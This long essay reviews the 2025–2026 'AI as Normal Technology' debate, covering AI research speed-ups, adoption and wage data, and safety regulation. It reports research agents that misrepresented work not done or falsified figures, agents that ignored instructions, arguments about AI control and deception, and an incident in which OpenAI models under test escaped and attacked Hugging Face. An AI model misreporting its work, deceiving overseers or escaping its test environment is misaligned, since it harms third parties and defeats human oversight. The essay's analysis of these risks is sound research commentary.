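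METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might have helped other AI developers. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's reasoning properly. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR did not observe any bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That should worry people who rely on bottlenecks to keep AI research slow, but a bottleneck may become visible only after the steps around it have sped up.

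If AI makes research go 1.7 times as fast, the speed-up may be close to its limit or may have just begun. By the formula for partial speed-ups, research reaches that pace when AI does 42 percent of the work a hundred times faster and doesn't affect the rest. Even if AI did that 42 percent infinitely fast, the figure would hardly change. But if AI's share rose to 90 percent, still at a hundred times the speed, research would go about nine times as fast.

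AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year before, but METR's conclusion covered only improvement on well-specified tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect quick progress on such tasks.

### Papers that the experts rejected

They helped run a trial on less well-specified work through CRUX, a project that tests AI on long, messy tasks. The trial, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), used the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is receiving unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for experiments.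 Researchers who had written the original papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the trial, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix, but this did not happen. The reviewers also thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and close to their own.

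The agents first ran into trouble when they had to judge their results. They dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other concluded from its failed experiments that the model's internal workings contained no useful signal, which one of the human experts called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, and both exceeded the page limit despite explicit instructions.

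AI reviewers had found many of the same faults. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Reliable AI reviewers could help automated research, since developers might use them to train better AI researchers. However, the trial can't show that the reviewers are reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times.

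Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders might also have preferred the methods they had spent months developing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their well-known views could have influenced the design, and they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. One critic thought that better supporting software would have fixed some of the failures, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* report. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with an OpenAI model and its own software, the model failed in much the same way. The results describe models from mid-2026 and may not hold for newer ones.

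Other tests had similar results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck 2026) describes a trial in which nine agents each wrote 15 papers that continued the work of scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had not done or gave figures that contradicted its records. The agents in the CRUX trial, by contrast, did not hide or misrepresent their results but still did poor research, so better honesty alone would not have been enough to make the research good.

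### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor explain these failures by distinguishing verifiable tasks from open-ended ones. In a verifiable task, such as making a model run faster, the goal is fixed and a program can score each attempt, so an agent can try thousands of changes and keep those that help. In an open-ended task, the researcher must also choose the hypothesis, decide what evidence would settle it, and recognise when to start again.

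Proving a stated theorem is a verifiable task, since software can check the proof. This helps explain why AI could prove long-standing conjectures in 2026, such as the one about quantum computing, but failed to write an acceptable conference paper. The proofs are still strong evidence against the idea that AI can only rearrange familiar solutions. Mathematicians had tried to find them and failed, so finding them took new ideas or new combinations of old ones. But nobody had to decide whether the problems were worth solving or the answers were good enough.

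AI research lies between these extremes. Companies can measure a model's speed or its score on a test, so agents can improve both by trial and error. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this will speed up some kinds of progress, but they don't think it will lead to broad self-improvement. Kirgis and colleagues are more cautious and say they don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended research. Their doubt is justified, because if most progress comes from many small measurable improvements, an agent with poor judgement might still produce much of it.

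In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one published too recently for the models to know about. The agents could run experiments and measure their progress, but their best attempt achieved only 15 percent of the human technique's improvement. This suggests that a shortage of good ideas can limit progress even when success is easy to measure. The test used a single technique, though, and people would probably also do badly if asked to match one particular discovery within a few days.

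Both sides can explain the evidence of 2026. *AI 2027* treats judgement as the next skill that AI will acquire, with research already accelerating without it. Narayanan and Kapoor see judgement as one of several bottlenecks and think others are likely to appear once it is removed. The most informative result would be for agents in a version of the CRUX trial to start producing papers that the experts accept. If AI research then did not speed up much further, Narayanan and Kapoor would have good evidence for their other bottlenecks. If it sped up several times over, they would have to rely entirely on obstacles outside the laboratory.

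### The statement of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, the same day *AI 2027* moved its forecasts forward, Kapoor and colleagues announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Their statement includes the two-by-two chart on which they place themselves among those who take both AI's transformative power and its bottlenecks seriously.

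The chart usefully separates Narayanan and Kapoor from people who think AI is mostly hype. It is less fair to *AI 2027*, which would presumably be in the corner for views that take bottlenecks lightly. Its authors signed a document saying that bottlenecks will keep AI normal until it can do virtually everything people can. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how long bottlenecks last as AI improves, which the chart can't show because it doesn't represent time.

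The statement keeps the essay's central claim that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do. It also still describes AI as a general-purpose technology and treats making AI models behave well as only one of several defences society needs. But the four theses that define STABL's outlook do not use the word "normal" and give no forecast measured in decades. They describe the present as a "turbulent period" in which institutions need serious reform.

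Self-improving AI has become much more prominent. The essay discussed it briefly, and the guide explained why. STABL's first research question is how to measure progress towards it. Kapoor and colleagues say they take it seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it, and they want early warning if theirs is wrong. They plan to repeat the CRUX trials regularly with newer models.

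They have also become more critical of the obstacles. The essay mainly used slow institutions as evidence that AI would spread slowly. The statement criticises people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, or who support bans on legal advice from AI. It treats finding a bottleneck as the first step, to be followed by asking whether the bottleneck is worth keeping. This is sensible, but it makes the original forecast harder to rely on. If STABL persuades governments to remove some of the bottlenecks, AI will spread faster than the history of electricity suggests, even if it never improves itself.

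## What adoption, wages and productivity show so far, 2022 to 2026

People who disagree about how fast AI will spread also disagree about how fast it has already spread. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls the debate "surreal", because new evidence seems to make each side more certain. The two sides disagree partly because they often quote different measures, such as how many people have access to AI, how many use it, how many hours they use it for, or how many workplaces have reorganised around it.

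### Access, use, hours and reorganisation

Much of the best American data comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 online per round. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports that 39.4 percent of them used generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) in August 2024. Among people with jobs, 28 percent used it at work and 10.6 percent used it there every day, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan compared the 39.4 percent figure with the share of working hours to argue that adoption happens "at human speed". Someone could cite the 39.4 percent figure alone to argue the opposite.

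The low range for hours is out of date. The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives 1 to 7 percent for late 2024, twice the earlier range. Growth in use can't explain the difference, because the economists' quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, shows use at work falling from 33 to 31 percent that autumn. They must have changed their estimation method.

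The table combines that series with figures from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and from the economists' series on time savings.

| Share of American workers or working hours | Late 2024 or early 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28% | 39% |
| Working hours in which AI helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
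| Working hours saved | 1.4% | 2.2% |

The number of weekly users rose by about 40 percent and assisted hours by about 50 percent, so assisted hours per user rose by only about a tenth. AI improved greatly over the same period. If weak models had been the main thing holding people back, existing users should have started to use AI much more.

These questions suit tools better than agents, though. A programmer who leaves an agent running overnight may get a week's work from it without adding to the assisted hours. The top answer to the question about time savings is "more than 4" hours, so a worker whose agents save thirty hours a week gives the same answer as one who saves five. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, based on a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults, suggests that such cases may no longer be rare. The hours data could therefore fail to show the start of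 a much faster change.

The reorganisation of work is harder to measure. In a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026, half said they used AI at work and 13 percent said they used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Only 21 percent said AI was transforming how work gets done at their workplace, as Stockton reports in *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. These answers are opinions, and an employee may call a new chatbot transformative when nothing else has changed.

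For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which they did with AI. In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers used AI, but no task had more than 70 percent of workers using it. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary (2026), fewer than 3 percent of tasks had at least half of workers using AI. Two people who do almost the same work therefore often differ in whether they use AI for it.

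Bick and colleagues think learning may explain part of this. Experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and people whose main tasks suit AI are more likely to try it on their other tasks too. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, describes a similar process in which a few enthusiasts show what is possible and most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy. He calls the adoption of generative AI so far "totally normal". His account of how people take up AI seems right, but it doesn't establish how long adoption will take, which could be four years or forty.

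### Why firms seem to lag behind their workers

Surveys of firms give much lower figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of American firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. But this figure counts every firm equally, and most firms are very small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), another Census study, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32 percent of workers.

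The wording of the survey question matters just as much. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A furniture maker that used a chatbot only for its invoices could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Just before the change, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* weighted the old answers by employment, found that only 11 percent of Americans were using AI at work, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". The new question gave 32 percent almost immediately. Neither figure is wrong, but joining the two series would make the change in wording look like a boom in adoption.

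The old series was growing fast too. Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the share of firms using AI rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. A survey of senior business leaders that November gave a figure of 78 percent, according to TechInformed. Part of the gap between workers and firms is real, because many workers use chatbots that their employers never bought. This probably matters more for diffusion than the exact percentages, because an employee can start using a chatbot alone but can't redesign the department.

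### Computers, the internet and electricity

To compare technologies fairly, Bick and colleagues count from each one's first mass-market product. They use the IBM PC of August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By its second anniversary, 39.5 percent of adults were using generative AI. The internet had reached only about half that share at the same age, and the personal computer was no further along at three years old.

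The starting dates are debatable. Small computers such as the Apple II went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make the computer's adoption look even slower. But if generative AI is dated from 2020, when OpenAI released its earlier model GPT-3, it took four years to reach 39 percent. The internet was probably at a similar level after four years, since it went from 20 percent in its second year to 60 percent in its seventh.

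Cost matters more, because ChatGPT was free and ran on equipment that most people already owned. In the 1980s a family had to buy an expensive computer, and in the 1990s it needed a modem and a subscription to use the internet. AI's fast adoption is therefore partly a result of the decades people spent buying computers and connecting them. Comparing use at work partly avoids this problem, because employers usually pay for the equipment. The 2024 paper found similar rates of work use for AI and the early PC, while the journal version finds AI somewhat ahead. AI's lead is much larger in use at home.

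Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that AI adoption has been fast by comparing ChatGPT with earlier technologies. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70 percent of American homes, and the telephone took about six. Later products spread faster, and a line fitted to the adoption times falls from about 40 years in 1900 to 17 in 2000. Extended to 2022, the trend implies that a new product would take about 8 years to reach 10 percent of homes and 13 years to reach 70 percent. Just under two years after ChatGPT's release, 10 percent of Americans were using it weekly, and about six months later 30 percent were.

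Epoch AI points out that this comparison is between individuals and households, and that the fitted line includes only products that eventually succeeded. A more basic problem is that homes needed little reorganisation to use electric lamps, while factories had to be rebuilt around motors. Opening a chatbot is more like switching on a lamp, so rapid household adoption doesn't contradict the forty-year delay in factories.

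The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found the same shortening in a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries since 1820. They estimated that countries had adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and had adopted newer ones sooner. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon a technology arrives, but falling further behind in how intensively people use it. Early arrival has therefore been a poor guide to heavy use, at least between countries.

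The result also depends heavily on which invention is taken as the starting point. AI reached most countries within a few years of the large language model, far sooner than the historical average, but it took longer than average if the count starts with the neural network, which dates from the 1950s or earlier.

### ChatGPT's first 100 million users

The best-known evidence for rapid adoption is a chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call it perhaps the most misleading item in the debate. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter had to grow slowly at first because they are of little use until a user's friends join. Spotify initially required an invitation, and Netflix charged for a small catalogue. The game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads grew about as fast as ChatGPT, though Threads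 turned out to be "something of a dud".

They also argue that two months is long enough only for curious people to try a product, and much too short for anyone to change how they work. They write that ChatGPT apparently grew only from 100 to 200 million users over the next year, so its growth had slowed sharply.

These are good objections to the chart, but the slowdown didn't last. Epoch AI cites reports of 110 million ChatGPT users in January 2024 and 500 million in April 2025, so the number doubled about every seven months. The two accounts disagree about early 2024, perhaps because they count users differently. Sustained growth at that size is better evidence of fast adoption than growth in the first two months. Paying users grew more slowly, from 6 million to 20 million, so their share fell from about 5.5 to 4 percent, and most of the new users evidently didn't find ChatGPT useful enough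 to pay for.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

If AI were already transforming work, people's earnings and hours should be changing. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark, where the authorities keep monthly records of every job. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, journalism, teaching and software development. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to the official records.

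They then compared how pay changed for people who started using chatbots with how it changed for similar people who didn't. If both groups' pay rose by 4 percent, for example, the estimated effect is zero. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the estimates for pay and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects above 2 percent. The results were no different for people who used chatbots daily or said they saved a lot of time.

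This is strong evidence against large early effects on pay, but it doesn't rule out small ones. In an earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated average time savings of 3 percent. If workers produced 3 percent more and received a third of the gain, their pay would rise by 1 percent, which is well within the margin of error. The records also end in December 2024, before most workplaces had capable agents.

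Where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied their own chatbots and trained people to use them, 93 percent of workers had used one and 28 percent did so daily. Where employers did none of these things, about 40 percent had used one and 7 percent did so daily. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had new tasks, such as checking AI's output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. Most users (85 percent) spent the time they saved on other tasks.

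Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few people switched to affect the average. Chatbots may not have caused the switches or the faster earnings growth, since ambitious people may be quicker both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most worrying labour-market evidence concerns people at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track employment in occupations whose tasks AI could do. The first version of their study, from August 2025, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. The comparison controlled for firm-wide changes,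 so the result isn't simply due to troubled companies employing many young programmers.

Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but they could also see which employers had adopted AI. The decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't, which suggests some other cause, such as a general fall in hiring for office jobs. This comparison could still miss an effect of AI if firms without it stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people or lost customers to rivals that used it. But their cuts would have to match the adopters' cuts almost exactly to produce this result.

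Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum reached a different conclusion with American data. After firms advertised for people to integrate generative AI, they employed fewer junior staff than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements are a good guide to who uses chatbots, since a firm can buy one without hiring a specialist. But the advertisements may be a better guide to which firms are rebuilding their work around AI, and those firms might cut junior jobs first.

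Studies of this kind also depend on ratings of what AI could do. According to Bick and colleagues, these ratings explain between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in actual use among occupations, depending on the rating used. Clerical workers use AI less than the ratings suggest. Random errors in the ratings would normally hide a real effect instead of creating a false one, but exposed occupations may share problems unrelated to AI.

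So far, any damage to employment has been too small to dominate national figures. In May 2026 Thompson noted that unemployment was still under 5 percent. That rate is compatible with real harm to people in their early twenties, because they make up a small part of the workforce.

### How much productivity growth AI could explain

ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (May 2025) noted that official statistics showed no marked increase in productivity, although a third of daily users said they saved at least four hours a week. A year later, Thompson still described economic growth as average. But SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* cites an estimate from early 2025 that generative AI had raised American labour productivity by 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release.

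The 1.3 percent figure is an indirect estimate. Bick and colleagues asked workers how much time they saved, found that it came to 1.6 percent of all working hours, and used a standard model of the economy to convert those hours into extra output. The estimate is not based on output measured in the national accounts, so it doesn't show whether the gain has appeared there.

The time savings in the table above suggest how large a productivity gain to look for. They rose by about 0.8 percentage points between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If workers turned all the saved time into output, labour productivity would have grown about 0.5 points a year faster. That would be a respectable contribution, since productivity grew by 1.3 percent a year between 2005 and 2016. But if growth rises by a point or more in a year, AI's help to individual workers can explain at most about half of the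 increase, unless the surveys badly underestimate the savings.

Half a point is also hard to detect. If productivity growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for other reasons, economists would need about sixteen years of data to distinguish an extra half point from luck with reasonable confidence. A few good or bad quarters in 2025 or 2026 are therefore weak evidence about whether AI is raising productivity. Hidden investment of the kind that produces a J-curve makes the figures even harder to interpret.

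Some of the economic growth credited to AI may also come from building it rather than using it. Capital spending by five big technology companies came to 1.31 percent of American GDP in 2025, according to TechInformed. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody uses it productively. The same article describes a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta that found productivity gains from AI, which varied by industry, and forecast larger ones in 2026, especially in finance and highly skilled services.

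Workers may misjudge the time they save. Their answers imply that they do AI-assisted work about a third faster, which is close enough to be believable given the median gain of 25 percent that Bick and colleagues cite from five randomised studies. But the time a worker saves on a report isn't a gain to the firm if a colleague then spends longer checking it.

### A thirteenfold fall in price

AI looks least like earlier technologies in how fast its price has fallen. The cost of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year on average. Roodman and Bye (2026) give a steep example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. A score of 75 percent on a difficult science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than eighteen months later.

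Roodman and Bye calculate that AI's price has fallen on average six times faster than the price of computing and 54 times faster than the price of electricity did in the century up to 1973, which implies that electricity became only about 5 percent cheaper each year. AI's price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 66 percent a quarter, and slows to 32 percent a quarter two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra for it.

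A lower price speeds up diffusion only where price is the obstacle. Most people can already use a chatbot for free, so cheaper models will do little to persuade those who don't. Firms also pay for more than the model. Suppose drafting a document with AI costs $1 and having a person check it costs $4. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI reduces the total from $5 to about $4.08, and a second 13-fold fall saves only another seven cents. One reader of the article made a similar point and suggested tracking the cost of a completed and checked task, which would probably fall far more slowly. Another pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors are paying part of the price.

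For heavy users the effect could be much larger. The OpenAI researchers who use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day could do the same work a year later for less than $2,000, if the trend holds for such work. Many smaller companies could then afford it. Cheap AI can also attempt a task many times or check its own answers, which may reduce human checking where a good automatic test exists. But buyers who always want the newest model may save nothing, because newer models tend to be larger and reason for longer.

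David told Triplett that falling computer prices did not determine how quickly firms would change, and the figures on AI use support his view so far. The price of a given level of AI performance fell more than tenfold a year, while the number of hours people worked with AI assistance grew by about half over the whole period.

### How well ordinary diffusion fits the data

The rapid spread of first use is evidence against the idea that people take decades to adopt a powerful technology. Even after allowing for cost, AI has spread at least as fast as the personal computer did at work, and much faster at home. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this and keep their forecast, because most of the decades they predict come from the later stage, when institutions reorganise. But individuals now seem likely to learn what AI is for in years rather than decades.

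The shallow use of AI is better evidence for "AI as Normal Technology". AI has spread to most occupations without becoming standard for any task, and its users have deepened their use only slightly while the models improved a great deal. Those who expect better AI to remove the obstacles to its own use have to explain why this has happened so little so far. They can answer that the models of 2025 were still mostly assistants, and that reliable agents will change the pattern.

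Stable wages and unremarkable productivity don't favour either side. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted them, and so did *AI 2027*, in which the important changes before superintelligence take place inside a few laboratories. Explosive growth that begins with gradual automation would also produce much the same wage and productivity figures at this stage.

Hours per user would be a more revealing measure, provided that surveys also counted the work agents do. If those hours kept growing at the present slow rate for several more years even as models improved, habits and institutions would be the more likely bottleneck. If the hours jumped soon after a more reliable agent appeared, without years of worker retraining first, the technology would have been the main cause of the delay.

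## Risk and regulation if AI is a normal technology, 2025 to 2026

Slow adoption gives people time to adjust to AI's economic effects, but it may not protect them from its dangers. A criminal with an AI model that is good at hacking can attack a hospital that has never used AI. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore defend their views on safety separately from their forecast of slow change. A reader can accept either view without the other, because the forecast depends on how organisations behave, while their relative calm about safety depends on whether people can limit AI's power and whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

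### Control by ordinary means

People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep very capable AI from gaining power, so they focus on alignment, or making AI's goals match what people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's capabilities to grow indefinitely, but they think people can keep it from gaining dangerous power.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject two extreme ways of controlling AI. One is to let the AI decide for itself what is safe. The other is to have a person approve every action, which either becomes a formality or makes the system lose out to a faster and less safe competitor. Practices familiar from engineering and computer security fall between these extremes, such as auditing systems, monitoring them and giving them only the permissions their work requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to produce most of this control, because poorly controlled AI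 makes too many mistakes to be good business, and they think regulation should fill the gaps.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the market leader, while Uber had a notoriously lax one and had to sell its self-driving unit. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But when a car hits somebody, it is easy to tell which company to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went worse, partly because researchers still can't agree on which harms its algorithms caused. Their argument therefore works best where people notice failures and can trace them to a company. They also leave out military AI. Scott Alexander rightly objects that this is a large omission, because armed forces use the same companies' models, and military competition could stop a government from restraining those companies.

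In the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, Alexander accepts control as part of a safety plan, but only while AI is about as capable as people. He cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will stop most criminals but nothing will stop Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry that an employee may be working for the other side. Alexander thinks a superintelligence would be as hard to stop as Mossad, so the sensible plan is to avoid making it an opponent. He also doubts that AI can defend people against misaligned AI if the defending system is misaligned too, since the two might cooperate.

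Narayanan and Kapoor say control is manageable if AI does not become much more capable than people who work with AI. They do not claim that auditing and limited permissions would contain a superintelligence. So their safety argument could hold even if AI diffuses quickly, but it depends on their disputed claim that AI will not far surpass people with good tools, especially at persuasion.

### Speculative risk

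In a famous thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with the example of a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with anything important. Alexander replies that companies are less careful than this. He cites the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. Its owner took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it questions after it returned.

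An AI might also behave well only until it has enough power to stop doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They say developers should look for it before and after release, using AI to help.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses, meaning that the true probability might be zero and further research could settle whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They didn't yet know whether it was on course to hit, and more observations resolved the question. The paper argues that an estimated 10 percent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it mostly reflects events that nobody can foresee.

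Alexander doubts this distinction because the chance of nuclear war also depends on existing facts that forecasters don't know, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. He adds that the social harms Narayanan and Kapoor take most seriously, such as a loss of trust, are just as hard to calculate.

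His more important objection is that people who are very uncertain about a danger often behave as if they knew it didn't exist. In early March 2020, some commentators expected COVID to keep spreading exponentially. Others thought the worst outcomes unlikely, relying on the usually good rule that the world rarely changes that fast. By the time the evidence was conclusive, it was too late for the best precautions.

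Whether to wait for better evidence depends on when it will arrive. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real, in which case it will cost $1,000 billion unless people prepare. Preparing costs $50 billion and always works. Research costs $5 billion and may or may not give an answer in time. If t is the chance that it does, then

expected cost of waiting = 5 + 0.1 × (50t + 1,000(1 − t)) = 105 − 95t billion dollars.

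If the answer is certain to come in time, waiting costs only $10 billion on average, far less than preparing at once. But waiting is cheaper only if t, the chance that the answer comes in time, is above 58 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the invented probabilities, since they think estimates of AI risk have no basis in similar past events or a precise model. Still, the example shows that classing a risk as speculative is a reason to wait only for someone who expects a timely warning, and people who expect AI to improve itself within a few years don't expect one.

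Alexander reads the essay as advising policymakers to neglect speculative risks. That reading is a little unfair, because the essay also recommends research to reduce the uncertainty and measures that would help whichever side is right.

### Resilience instead of restricted access

Narayanan and Kapoor organise most of those measures around resilience, a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. They contrast resilience with non-proliferation, which tries to limit who can get powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models (those anyone can download and run).

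"AI as Normal Technology" argues that defenses against misuse belong mostly outside the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief. Training a model to refuse it would block honest customers, and a thief could split the job into innocent-looking pieces. Spam filters and safer browsers protect the victim whoever wrote the email. Restrictions on who can build AI also get harder to enforce as it becomes cheaper to build. If those restrictions succeeded, most software would depend on a few models, and a flaw in one could affect everybody, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

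Narayanan and Kapoor group resilience policies into four categories. Three should help whatever AI turns out to be, through policies such as protecting the press, hiring technical experts into government and building early-warning systems. The fourth, which includes encouraging open-weight models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They acknowledge this risk but still recommend the policies in that category, cautiously and with readiness to reverse course. Reversing course is harder with open-weight models than with most policies, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

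Alexander is surprised by the claim that spreading AI beyond anyone's control would make governments better at responding to shocks. He asks whether a government could more easily cut off a terrorist group's money in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. He also denies wanting to ban open models while leaving big companies alone. He would concentrate on the companies, which he expects to reach dangerous capabilities first. But both sides support transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and he calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies".

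### Derek Thompson's half agreement

Thompson accepted the economic half of the argument in May 2026. He said a new technology normally brings problems such as financial bubbles, lost jobs, a chaotic early period before safety rules, and contests like the one between locks and lockpicks. But he noted that cars had never turned themselves into fighter jets or viruses. He concluded that AI's risks are abnormal because it develops abilities that even its developers do not expect, and that this justifies "extraordinary" regulation, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

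Narayanan and Kapoor replied two weeks later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow diffusion is no defence against misuse. They then give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- **It is precautionary.** The government restricts something because of harm it expects, without evidence that the harm has happened, and perhaps when a milder remedy exists.
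- **It burdens people who are not directly responsible.** An example is a rule for AI companies that aims to stop criminals from misusing their products.
- **It bypasses normal government.** A president might act by emergency declaration or executive order, for instance.

The more of these marks a policy has, the stronger its justification should be. They don't object to every policy that has one. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure and think voluntary tests before release could give defenders useful time.

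They point out that nuclear non-proliferation has taken a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It partly worked because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI needs no equivalent material, and rivals can match the leading models within months. A government serious about restricting AI would therefore have to keep extending its powers, perhaps to what researchers may publish. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up, and encryption made online banking possible.

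The contrast with uranium is somewhat overstated, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. The contrast is much stronger for existing models, because copying one takes no rare material. Encryption is also a convenient precedent, because it mainly protects people. Narayanan and Kapoor do mention dynamite, which terrorists used widely and which led Americans to accept more surveillance.

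They cite computer security as evidence that resilience works. Automatic tools that anyone can download have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute reply admits that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that a 15-year-old once brought down some of the biggest shopping sites and search engines. It also warns that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended now.

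But these defences have to spread through the same slow institutions as every other use of AI. If a hospital needs 24 months to replace its vulnerable systems, and restrictions keep dangerous models from criminals for four months, the hospital is still exposed for 20 months. If it could replace them in six months, the same restrictions would cut its exposure from six months to two. Delay and resilience therefore work better together. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that short delays can help, but they blame a weak federal government for the lack of investment in resilience, and say it had taken no concrete action even on policies that both camps support. Narayanan had earlier told a World Bank audience, in slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that preparation for catastrophic risks was "on track", which the reply to Thompson makes hard to believe.

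### Agents that left their tests

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack and had already reported it to the police. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software. The models escaped through the systems around the test and attacked Hugging Face. Many observers called the incident a warning shot, although the immediate harm was limited.

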